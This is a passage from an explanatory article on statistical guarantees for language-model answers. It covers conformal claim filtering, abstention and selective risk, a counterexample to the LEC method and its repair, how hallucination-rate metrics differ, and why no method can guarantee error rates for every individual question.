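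On a third dataset, ExpertQA, the older method reached 91% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, so it missed the 95% target. Noh and colleagues don't explain this, but it could happen if many claims tied for the highest possible confidence, since no threshold on the scale would then separate the true ones from the false ones. A theorem about an idealised procedure doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation meets the theorem's conditions.

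### When one claim depends on another

In a mathematical argument, removing a doubtful step can leave later steps without support. For example, a proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = *p*/*q*, derives *p*² = 2*q*², and concludes that *p*² is even. If a filter removes *p*² = 2*q*², the reader has no reason to accept the conclusion. To avoid this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed in 2025 drawing a graph of which claims depend on which, and removing any claim that depends on a removed one. Their guarantee is stronger because a remaining claim counts as correct only if everything it depends on is correct too.

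This makes filtering even more destructive, particularly if the confidence score is crude. Rubin-Toles and colleagues scored each claim by how often it recurred when the model solved the problem again. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a correct solution that used Vieta's formulas, a less common technique that the model rarely repeated. At a target of 94%, the Rubin-Toles method removed all 12 claims. In another solution, it kept an invalid claim because the model had made the same claim repeatedly.

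Hittesdorf and colleagues instead train a scorer that combines recurrence with other features, such as a claim's place in the graph. Ordinary training adjusts a scorer in many tiny steps, which works poorly with yes-or-no decisions because a tiny step usually doesn't change whether the filter keeps a claim. During training, they therefore replace each decision with a smooth approximation, so that a claim can be, say, 70% kept. On new problems, the system uses the exact rules again, and the usual guarantee applies.

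On 202 competition mathematics problems, the trained scorer kept an average of 2.3 claims per solution, out of an average of 7.3, at a target of 95%. The older method kept 1.4. On a second dataset, FELM, the trained scorer kept more claims at most targets but fewer at targets from 92% to 94%. On the competition problems, it removed every claim when the target was 98% or higher, although 81% of the solutions had been entirely correct to begin with. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration problems.

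Wang and colleagues' system computes a risk score while the model is still reasoning and stops as soon as the score passes a calibrated threshold. The score must never fall as the reasoning grows, since otherwise the system might stop when continuing would have brought the score back under the threshold. They therefore add a fixed penalty for each step, which must be large enough to outweigh any drop in the rest of the score. Nobody can compute the exact size needed for all possible questions, so they estimate it from the calibration data. In practice, their guarantee depends on this estimate as well as on exchangeability.

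They also offer a different guarantee, that the output includes every correct step with a probability of at least 1 − α. This prevents blank answers but lets mistakes through. At a target of 90%, solutions still contained about 0.5 incorrect steps on average. Anyone told that a system has "a 90% guarantee" should therefore ask what the 90% refers to.

### Who decides what is correct

The table gives results from these studies at a target of 95%. The search agent's figures are for GPT-6 Luna. The two rows for MATH, a collection of competition problems, use different solutions, so they don't show which method is better.

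| Method | Dataset | Answers with no incorrect claim left | Claims kept | Judge of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | MedLFQA (medical questions) | 95% | 30% | GPT-3.5-Turbo, using a reference answer |
| | WikiBio (biographies) | 95% | 13% | GPT-3.5-Turbo, using Wikipedia passages |
| | ExpertQA (professionals' questions) | 95% | 10% | The experts who wrote the questions |
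| Trained scorer | MATH | 96% | 32% | Two annotators with a strong mathematical background |
| | FELM (mixed questions) | 95% | 46% | The dataset's authors |
| Stopping early | MATH | 94% | 22% | Labels from earlier datasets |
| | GSM8K (school word problems) | 95% | 18% | Labels from earlier datasets |
| | World-knowledge questions | 95% | 14% | Labels from earlier datasets |
| Search agent | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 98% | 24% | A model from the family that wrote the answers |
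| | Natural Questions | 98% | 11% | The same |
| | TriviaQA | 98% | 43% | The same |

The meaning of "correct" varies by row. In the medical dataset, a claim is correct if GPT-3.5-Turbo classifies it as substantiated by the reference answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly defines a correct claim as one that scores high enough on a function comparing it with a reference text. Another model may compute the score, and the researchers choose the threshold.

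The guarantee holds whichever judge is used, because the proof doesn't assume that claims judged "correct" are true. The guarantee bounds the probability that the judge would reject at least one of the remaining claims. Two competent judges could disagree and produce different thresholds. For example, they could disagree about the claim that amitriptyline is not used for anxiety disorders, because regulators generally license it for other conditions but doctors sometimes prescribe it for anxiety.

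A strict judge mostly makes the filter remove more than it needs to, because rejecting true claims that the reference text doesn't mention tends to raise the threshold. A lenient judge is more dangerous. Suppose the judge would reject something in 5% of filtered answers, and in another 4% it would approve everything although one of the claims is false. Then as many as 9% of the answers could contain a false claim, and the developer can promise only that the other 91% don't. Conformal prediction puts no limit on the 4%. To estimate it, someone has to check the judge's decisions against a better source.

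The achieved rates in the table can't reveal this problem, because each study used the same kind of labels to set the threshold and to test the result. The risk is probably greatest when the same model or closely related models write the answers, rate confidence in them and judge them. A false claim based on a shared misconception could then get both a high confidence score and the judge's approval. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote and judged the medical answers and the biographies, but it at least had a reference text to check them against.

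## How error rates are bounded for systems that may abstain

A patient who gets a "Yes" from an AI system needs to know how often the system is wrong when it answers. Conformal filters don't bound this rate because they count blank answers as successes. Other methods try to bound it directly for systems that either give a single answer or abstain.

Retention is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why systems with different retention are hard to compare. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower selective risk, 1% against 10%, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it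 was most confident about.

The idea of letting a classifier refuse is much older than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule accepts the most probable label only if its probability is above a threshold. A higher threshold should lower the error rate but increase refusals. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. Many researchers now follow them in reporting selective risk together with retention, which they call "coverage".

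Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, but language models are sometimes very confident in false answers. So a developer who sets the threshold at .95 can't conclude that at least 95% of the answers will be right, and has to check the threshold against questions with known answers.

Split conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem by itself, even if the system answers only when the prediction set contains a single label. Suppose there are two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and the sets miss the correct label 5% of the time. If 40% of the sets contain one label and the rest contain both, all the errors are in the single-label sets, because a set with both labels can't be wrong. The selective risk is then .05/.40, or 12.5%. Empty sets complicate the calculation, since each one counts as an error although the system gives no answer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that several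 earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate.

### A threshold with a confidence bound

The basic method for bounding selective risk gives each answer an uncertainty score and withholds the answer if the score is too high. The score can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Another common score is semantic entropy, which is high when the model gives answers with different meanings to the same question. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose the threshold as follows:

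1. Run the model on the calibration set, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is correct.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that the system would give and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. This is higher than the observed error rate, to allow for the possibility that the calibration answers were unusually good by luck.
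4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there isn't one, don't answer any questions.

The calculation is simplest when the system makes no errors. Suppose the developer fixed the threshold in advance and the system gave *n* calibration answers, all correct. If its true selective risk were *p*, the probability of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability .05:

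*p* = 1 − .05^(1/*n*)

For this to be at most .01, *n* must be at least 299, or 473 if there is one error. Only questions the system answers count toward *n*, so if it answers 40% of the calibration questions, the developer needs about 750 of them to get 299 answers.

With conformal prediction, 99 calibration cases were enough to guarantee an error rate of 1%, but only on average over calibration sets, so some sets could produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Under the confidence bound, if the true selective risk at the chosen threshold is above 1%, at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the developer to approve it.

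Dong and Shinnou's method can use either the exact calculation above, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, or Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to compute but much looser. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developer would need 14,979 answers without an error instead of 299.

The requirement of 299 error-free answers is correct only for a threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds is more likely to find one that passes by chance. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too loose and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − .95²⁰, or about 64%. Real thresholds share many of the same answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing the 5% among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the required number of error-free answers rises to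 597. But their printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and allows the full 5% each time, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Errors minus a share of the answers

Another approach is to rewrite the target so that it no longer contains a ratio. Selective risk is at most α exactly when

expected errors − α × expected answers ≤ 0,

provided that the system answers at least some questions. With a target of 1% and 800 answers, 8 errors give exactly zero, since 8 − .01 × 800 = 0. A ninth error would bring the total to 1, and with only 7 errors it would be −1.

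The Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) method uses this form to set thresholds. It accepts a threshold if the total on the calibration set is −1 or lower, and it uses the loosest threshold that passes. This test is much less demanding than the confidence bound. With 800 answers and a target of 1%, LEC allows 7 errors, while the Clopper–Pearson bound allows 3 even for a threshold fixed in advance. If there are no errors, LEC needs only 100 answers to accept a threshold.

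LEC's creators said that it kept the selective risk within the target on average, over calibration sets and new questions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proved that this isn't always true. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who stop a model's reasoning early, though it includes some of LEC's creators.)

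The total can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, because each additional correct answer lowers it by α and each additional error raises it by 1 − α. With a 1% target, one error cancels out 99 correct answers. A threshold can therefore fail even when a looser one passes. Because LEC always takes the loosest threshold that passes, it tends to select thresholds at which the calibration answers happened to turn out well. The new question played no part in that choice, so there is no reason to expect its answer to turn out equally well.

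### A counterexample and its repair

Wang and colleagues' counterexample has a target of 20% and 25 calibration cases. Uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and whether an answer is correct depends only on its score:

| Uncertainty score | Share of questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to .10 | 10% | All correct |
| .10 to .20 | 10% | All wrong |
| .20 to .60 | 40% | All correct |
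| .60 to 1 | 40% | All wrong |

A threshold of .60 would meet the target, because the system would answer 60% of questions and get a sixth of those answers wrong. Any threshold above .625 would exceed the target. Suppose that, by chance, the calibration set contains 3 cases from the first band, none from the second, 12 from the third and 10 from the fourth. The first 15 answers are all correct, so the total is 0 − .2 × 15 = −3. Two errors from the fourth band raise it to only −1.4, which still passes, so LEC sets the threshold at the score of the second error. That score is about .67 on average, and the true selective risk there is about 26%.

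Other calibration sets produce thresholds that are too strict, and in about 54% of these sets no threshold passes, so the system answers nothing. But the mistakes don't quite balance. Wang and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways 25 cases can fall into the four bands and found that LEC answers 26% of new questions and gets 20.8% of those answers wrong.

Even this small excess in an artificial example refutes the guarantee, which was supposed to hold for any pattern of errors as long as the cases were exchangeable. In tests with real questions, LEC's error rate exceeded its target in 21 of 60 combinations of model, dataset and target. Most of these excesses could be due to how the researchers happened to split the questions, but four, all on TriviaQA, were harder to explain that way.

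Wang and colleagues repair the method by building up a reserve before they loosen the threshold. They use separate data to find a strict threshold, the anchor, with a selective risk well below the target. The reserve is

share of questions answered × (target − selective risk).

For example, if the target is 20%, an anchor that answers half of all questions with a selective risk of 4% has a reserve of 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08. The reserve used in practice is lower, to allow for sampling error.

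The procedure then uses the final calibration set to loosen the threshold, but only as far as the next *h* calibration answers after the anchor. A new question has at most an *h*/(*n* + 1) chance of falling in this stretch, by the same kind of rank argument that supports conformal prediction. Even if every such answer were wrong, this would use up at most (1 − α)*h*/(*n* + 1) of the reserve, so the procedure sets *h* to keep that amount within the reserve. In one run with 2,738 calibration cases, a target of 20% and a reserve of about .0806, *h* was 275. In the counterexample, the reserve is only .02 and there are only 25 cases, so *h* is zero and the system stays at the anchor, where it answers 10% of questions and makes no errors.

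The repaired guarantee combines two kinds of probability. The researchers are 95% confident that the anchor has the reserve they calculated. If it does, the selective risk averages no more than the target across final calibration sets and new questions, but it may exceed the target for a particular calibration set.

### How many answers survive

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, at a target of 20%. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge consist of multiple-choice questions about common sense and science, respectively. Each cell gives retention, then selective risk.

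| Dataset | No abstention | LEC | Anchor only | Anchor, then loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100%, 16.0% | 100%, 16.0% | 67%, 5.4% | 78%, 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 100%, 4.7% | 100%, 4.7% | 93%, 2.6% | 100%, 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | 100%, 39.0% | 64%, 20.2% | 37%, 9.9% | 39%, 10.4% |

On CommonsenseQA the model met the target without abstaining, yet the repaired method withheld 22% of its answers. Much of this loss came from choosing the anchor with the largest reserve. When the researchers instead chose the loosest anchor they could certify, the system answered almost every question on CommonsenseQA and 53% of those on TriviaQA. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 45% of TriviaQA questions. With the main version of the method, the researchers could certify an anchor for this model in only 2 of 100 runs, and it answered 0.4% of the questions on average.

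On CommonsenseQA, 23% of the answers the system added by loosening the threshold were wrong, which is above the 20% target, although the selective risk across all answers was only 7.8%. The very safe answers below the anchor lowered the overall risk enough to let the system add riskier ones.

The repair corrects the mathematics, but the repaired method may not be the best choice for a developer. Versions of Learn then Test, an older method that checks thresholds with statistical tests and gives a high-probability guarantee, kept more answers than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations. The repaired method also needs labels for both of its stages. On CommonsenseQA it needs 6,572 labels, compared with 2,738 for LEC.

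Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee to get a simpler method. They require the total to pass at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate, which rules out a loose threshold that passes only because a lucky run followed a bad one. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows but doesn't strictly bound the error rate at any particular size.

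In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a target of 15%, the method kept 46.2% of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with a selective risk of 14.3%. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it kept 58.7% with a selective risk of 13.8%. It kept 6 to 7 percentage points more than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but that method is fairly easy to beat.

All these targets are much looser than the 1% in the drug example. The strictest one that Wang and colleagues tried was 5%.

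### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". TruthRL, for example, gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues compared three such training methods against thresholds, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For a fair comparison, they adjusted each threshold so that the system answered as many questions as the trained model did.

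Another method tested was to train a model only to answer correctly and add a threshold afterwards. This method used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk.

| Trained method | Average retention | Trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold (semantic entropy) | Trained for accuracy, with a threshold (probe) |
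|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model by answering more questions correctly, an improvement that training for accuracy also provides. It was apparently no better at deciding when to abstain. The original model would have wrongly answered 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, and 85% of those excluded by a threshold on semantic entropy.

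Accuracy training with a probe (the last column) has a small lead over TruthRL that depends on the model. It had a lower selective risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, each with a different reward for abstaining. It did much better on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but slightly worse on average on the other two models.

Thresholds have a clearer advantage when a developer wants a guarantee, because the developer can tighten the threshold if the confidence bound on the error rate is too high. A developer could also calculate a bound for a model trained with TruthRL, but would have no easy way to make the model more cautious if that bound was too high. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its retention by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. The figures in the table are measured error rates, not guarantees, and even the lowest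 is about one wrong answer in five.

Prompts can also reduce errors. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information they needed for each question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least .90. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the models answered 88%, and their selective risk was about 10%, compared with 13% when they had to answer everything. The share of *all* questions they got wrong fell further, from 13.1% to 8.9%, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to about 11.5%. Şenol doesn't treat the .90 as a calibrated probability, so the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

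### Selective risk and the "hallucination rate"

Şenol calls the share of all questions that a model gets wrong its "hallucination rate". The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same name for something else. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, and is a poor guide to how far to trust the answers the model gives. Suppose two models both have a hallucination rate of 50%. One answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, so its selective risk is 5/95, or about 5%. The other answers 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, so its selective risk is 40/60,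 or about 67%.

On the test's results page, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These rates don't measure how many questions a model can answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and by that measure OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

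The published scores make it possible to estimate selective risk for some models. The test's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and given no answer, or only a partial one, to the other 10%. The same 22 wrong answers per 100 questions can then yield three different error rates:

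| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 22/100 | 22% |
| Selective risk, ignoring partial answers | 22/90 | 24% |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | 22/32 | 69% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 63% of the questions and got about 7% of those wrong. It was wrong much less often than Claude Fable 5.1 when it answered, but it answered fewer questions correctly, about 59% compared with 68%. Neither model's selective risk on this test bounds its error rate elsewhere. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so a patient's questions about drugs could be easier or harder than those in the test.

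## What an average guarantee says about a single answer

The patient who asked about two drugs has one question, but a 1% error rate is an average over many questions. A developer could honestly quote the same 1% after averaging over different collections of cases, and some of those collections matter much more to the patient than others.

| Guarantee | What the 1% is an average over | Can the developer get it? |
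|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | All the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and all the questions users might ask | Yes, if the cases are exchangeable |
| Calibration-conditional coverage | All the questions users might ask, given the one calibration set the developer has | Yes, with high confidence, if the cases are independent |
| Selective risk | Only the questions the system answers | Yes, with the methods for systems that may abstain |
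| Group coverage | The questions in one named group, such as those about elderly patients | Yes, if the developer names the group in advance and has enough cases from it |
| Pointwise coverage | Whatever can still vary for one exact question | Not usefully, without strong assumptions |

Whether two particular drugs are safe together is not a matter of chance. If the model also always responds to the question in the same way, only the calibration set could have been different. Once that is fixed, the system is simply right or wrong about these two drugs.

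An average can also be wrong for a particular output. Suppose a conformal procedure outputs sets of labels chosen from "safe", "caution" and "dangerous", and the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time. A set with all three labels is certain to contain the correct one, and an empty set is certain not to. Someone who sees either of these sets shouldn't be 90% confident that it contains the correct label.

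### One calibration set

A developer usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every user. If the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, the coverage of that threshold follows a known distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give it as Beta((1 − α)(*n* + 1), α(*n* + 1)) when (1 − α)(*n* + 1) is a whole number. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of .10, this is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is .90, and its standard deviation is

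√(.90 × .10 / 101) ≈ .03.

The proportions of the population that score below each of the 99 calibration scores behave like random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, so its coverage is the 90th smallest of those numbers, which is usually near .90 but rarely exactly .90.

About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below .90, and about 6% give coverage below .85. Large shortfalls are more likely with smaller sets. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate that with 30 cases and the same target, coverage falls below .85 about 15% of the time and below .80 about 4% of the time.

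With a target error rate of 1% and the minimum of 99 cases, the true error rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because every answer depends on the same threshold. In the earlier example of a hundred independent answers, the probability that all of them were right was .37. For the next hundred prediction sets from this procedure, it is 99/199, or about .50, but a run of errors is also more likely.

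A developer can largely solve this problem by collecting more data and aiming a little higher. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a simple rule. To be 1 − δ confident that the error rate is at most α, run the procedure with a target of

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With 1,000 calibration cases, a developer who wants to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage should aim for 93.9%. An exact calculation, which Vovk also gives, lowers this to about 91.5%.

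These figures depend on the calibration cases being independent. Ramos and colleagues show that clustered or otherwise dependent cases change the distribution. As an extreme example, suppose the 99 cases are 33 questions that each appear three times. The threshold is then the 30th smallest of 33 different scores, and the coverage for a new question follows Beta(30, 4), which has a mean of about .88 and a standard deviation of more than .05. So a developer who collects many questions from a few patients has less evidence than the size of the calibration set suggests.

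### Easy questions and hard questions

More data doesn't help when errors are concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and gets 10 of them wrong:

| Questions | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Hard | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The developer can truthfully report an error rate of 1%, but a patient with a hard question is about 80 times as likely to get a wrong answer as one with an easy question. A larger calibration set would let the developer estimate that average more precisely, but it wouldn't change either patient's chance of getting a wrong answer.

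An overall bound does limit the error rate in large groups. If the overall error rate is α and a group makes up a share δ of the questions, the group's error rate can't be higher than α/δ. In the example, the overall rate is 1% and hard questions make up 10% of the total, so their error rate can be at most 10%, and it is already close to that. But if a group makes up only 1% of the questions, the system could get every question in that group wrong.

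Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions of how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure are right 95% of the time overall. The predictions could still always be wrong for patients under 25, if few enough patients are that young. In Vovk's example, a system with a 5% error rate is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. He suggests that both groups could object to the 5% figure. The men's predictions are wrong more often than promised, and the women's are probably vaguer than they needed to be.

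The patient may not be able to tell whether she belongs to the group that matters most to her. If 2% of the drug pairs people ask about are dangerous, a system with an overall error rate of 1% could fail to warn about half of them. Vovk describes a way to control the error rate separately for each correct label, so a developer could set a stricter limit for "dangerous" than for "safe".

Differences between groups also show up in real tests. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* filtered answers from Gemma-3 12B on eight topics. With a single threshold and a target of 80%, about 88% of the filtered answers about films contained no false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks did.

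### Why no method can cover every question

Ideally, the developer would guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for every exact question. Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully do this from a finite amount of data, if the guarantee has to hold however questions and answers are distributed. Roughly, the argument goes as follows:

1. The patient asks a question that isn't in the calibration set. For every similar question in the set, the correct label was "safe".
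2. Imagine a second world that differs only for a tiny range of questions around hers, where the correct label is "dangerous". If one question in a million falls in this range, a calibration set of 1,000 cases will contain none of them 99.9% of the time.
3. The developer would therefore almost always have the same data in both worlds, and the system would give the patient the same prediction set.
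4. The guarantee has to hold in both worlds. So her set must contain "safe" at least 99% of the time and, since the range can be as narrow as we like, "dangerous" at least 99% of the time too.
5. The same argument applies to "caution". On average, the set must contain at least 2.97 of the three labels, which makes it practically useless.

A system could meet the guarantee by ignoring the question, giving all three labels 99% of the time and none the other 1%. If it were predicting a number, such as blood pressure, it could give an infinitely wide range instead of all three labels.

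The developer could rule out the second world by assuming that similar questions have similar answers. This assumption is fairly plausible for questions about how blood pressure depends on age, but less plausible for questions about drugs, because changing one word can change the correct answer from "safe" to "dangerous".

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a question that has a positive probability of being asked again, as any question typed in words does. Vovk points out that a system could calibrate on copies of such a question alone. But a 1% guarantee would require 99 copies, and if one user in a million asks the question, the developer would need about 99 million calibration cases to collect them. Anyone who had 99 correctly labelled copies would also already know the answer.

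Barber and colleagues considered the weaker aim of guaranteeing the error rate in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A developer can do this by reducing the overall error rate from 1% to 0.1%, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its rate would be at most 1%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for predictions of numbers, no method can do substantially better. The guarantee is hard to improve on because "every group" includes groups nobody would think to check, such as the 10% of questions the system handles worst.

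### Thresholds that vary with the question

A developer can do much better by choosing the groups in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, using its own data. A 1% guarantee for eight non-overlapping groups then requires at least 792 calibration cases. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious threshold among the groups a case belongs to.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another partial way around the impossibility result, using numerical features instead of groups. For example, the developer might score each question by how difficult it seems and let the threshold depend on that score. Coverage then stays on target under any reweighting of the questions that the chosen features can express. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every exact question, but stronger than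 one that holds only for the overall average.

Two projects have tested thresholds that vary by question on language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* uses part of the calibration data to learn how strict the threshold should be, based on the question's wording. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses features such as estimated difficulty. In the first project, success means that a filtered answer contains no false claims. In the second, a model produces several answers to the same question, and success means that the system keeps at least one correct answer.

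| Test | Target | Result reported | One threshold | Varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, eight topics | 80% | Average distance from the target | 3.60 points | 0.87 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, eight topics | 80% | Average distance from the target | 6.45 points | 0.85 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, artworks | 80% | Success rate | 65% | 81% |
| GSM8K, five levels of difficulty | 95% | Success rate in the worst group | 80% | 88% |
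| TriviaQA, two groups | 70% | Success rate in the worse group | 49% | 63% or 69%, depending on the version |
| Artificial data, ten levels of difficulty | 90% | Success rate in the worst group | 57% | 89% |

These are large improvements, but the methods guarantee less than they achieved in these results. The first method still guarantees only the overall success rate. As it improved on artworks, its filter also removed more of the claims in those answers, 89% instead of 81%. Giving each topic its own threshold instead reduced the average distance from the target to 0.33 points for Mistral and 0.50 for Gemma. So naming the groups still works better when a developer knows which ones matter.

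Ye and colleagues' method has a guarantee that depends on features, but its worst group on GSM8K was still below the target. One reason is that their features can't express a reweighting toward a single band of difficulty, such as the hardest fifth of the questions. Another is that the lowest of five measured rates will usually be a little low by chance. Ye and colleagues also tested a threshold that varied with difficulty but lacked the conformal correction, and it did equally well in the worst group on GSM8K. Much of the benefit there seems to come simply from taking difficulty into account.

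The choice of features matters a lot. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues' basic version succeeded on 63% of questions in the worse group when it used the features they preferred. This fell to 45%, lower than with a single threshold, when it used only a measure of how much the model's answers varied. They also used their preferred features to define the two groups in the test, which favours those features. Dividing the questions another way might reveal a group with a much lower success rate.

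### The reference class problem

The reference class problem that Venn raised about the consumptive Englishman also applies to a question put to an AI system, because the question belongs to many groups with different error rates. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses Hans Reichenbach's influential rule of using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics.

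The two parts of this rule conflict. Suppose the patient is 80 and asks about a rare combination of drugs. In the calibration set, the system was wrong on 1% of all drug questions, 3% of questions about patients over 75, and 6% of questions about rare combinations. Only four questions were about rare combinations for patients over 75, and the system got all four right. This narrowest group has an observed error rate of zero, but with so few cases, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is 53%.

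The developer could use one of the wider groups instead, but neither the group of older patients nor the group of rare combinations contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule gives no basis for choosing between 3% and 6%. Buchholz credits this objection to Alan Hájek. Wesley Salmon proposed using only features that change the probability, which at least stops us from narrowing the group by the day of the week. But we also need data to find out whether a feature changes the probability.

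*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a similar argument among psychologists in the middle of the twentieth century. Gordon Allport denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought the causes in that delinquent's own life make it certain either that he will reoffend or that he won't. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of objection by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn anything from earlier patients either.

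Paul Meehl, who mostly sided with the statisticians, gave an example that helps show what each side gets right. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The 90% was a sensible estimate until we heard about the leg. The patient may be in the same position if she takes a third drug she didn't mention. The developer's 1% could be accurate for questions worded like hers, but she would still have good reason not to apply it to herself.

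Recht argues that statistical rules beat expert judgment in comparisons of the two almost by definition, because everyone has agreed to score the predictions by their average success. An error-rate guarantee uses the same kind of score. It gives the developer a reason to adopt the procedure, but a patient cares how the procedure does on her question.

Buchholz is more optimistic about neural networks. They can use many features, which corresponds to a narrow group, and learn from many cases, which makes the statistics reliable. They can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz concludes that they overcome the problem in some settings. But our only evidence that they predict new cases well is their average success on those cases, which doesn't establish how reliable they are on a particular one.

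### Making many predictions at once

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argued in 2025 that the reference class problem is less serious when someone makes many predictions. They agree that it remains for an individual case, and they think training a model just finds groups automatically. But they deny that uncertainty about individuals has to lead to uncertainty about which model to use.

They start from multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of the system's answers is wrong. The model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, in every group, its average estimate is close to the actual error rate. The groups may overlap, so a developer can include both older patients and rare combinations. If the estimates are wrong for some group, the developer can correct them, which also makes the model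 more accurate overall.

Two models could still pass all these tests and disagree about many questions. Roth and Tolbert's solution, which they developed with Scott Weinstein, uses the disagreement itself to define a new group:

1. Collect the questions on which model A's estimate is much higher than model B's. Suppose there are 2,000 of them, and the average estimates are 9% and 1%.
2. Check how many of those answers were actually wrong. Whatever the result, at least one model must be off by 4 percentage points or more. If 40 answers were wrong, the actual rate is 2%, so A is off by 7 points and B by 1.
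3. Correct the model that did badly, which reduces its average squared error.
4. Repeat this, in both directions, until large disagreements are rare. The process must end because a squared error can't fall below zero.

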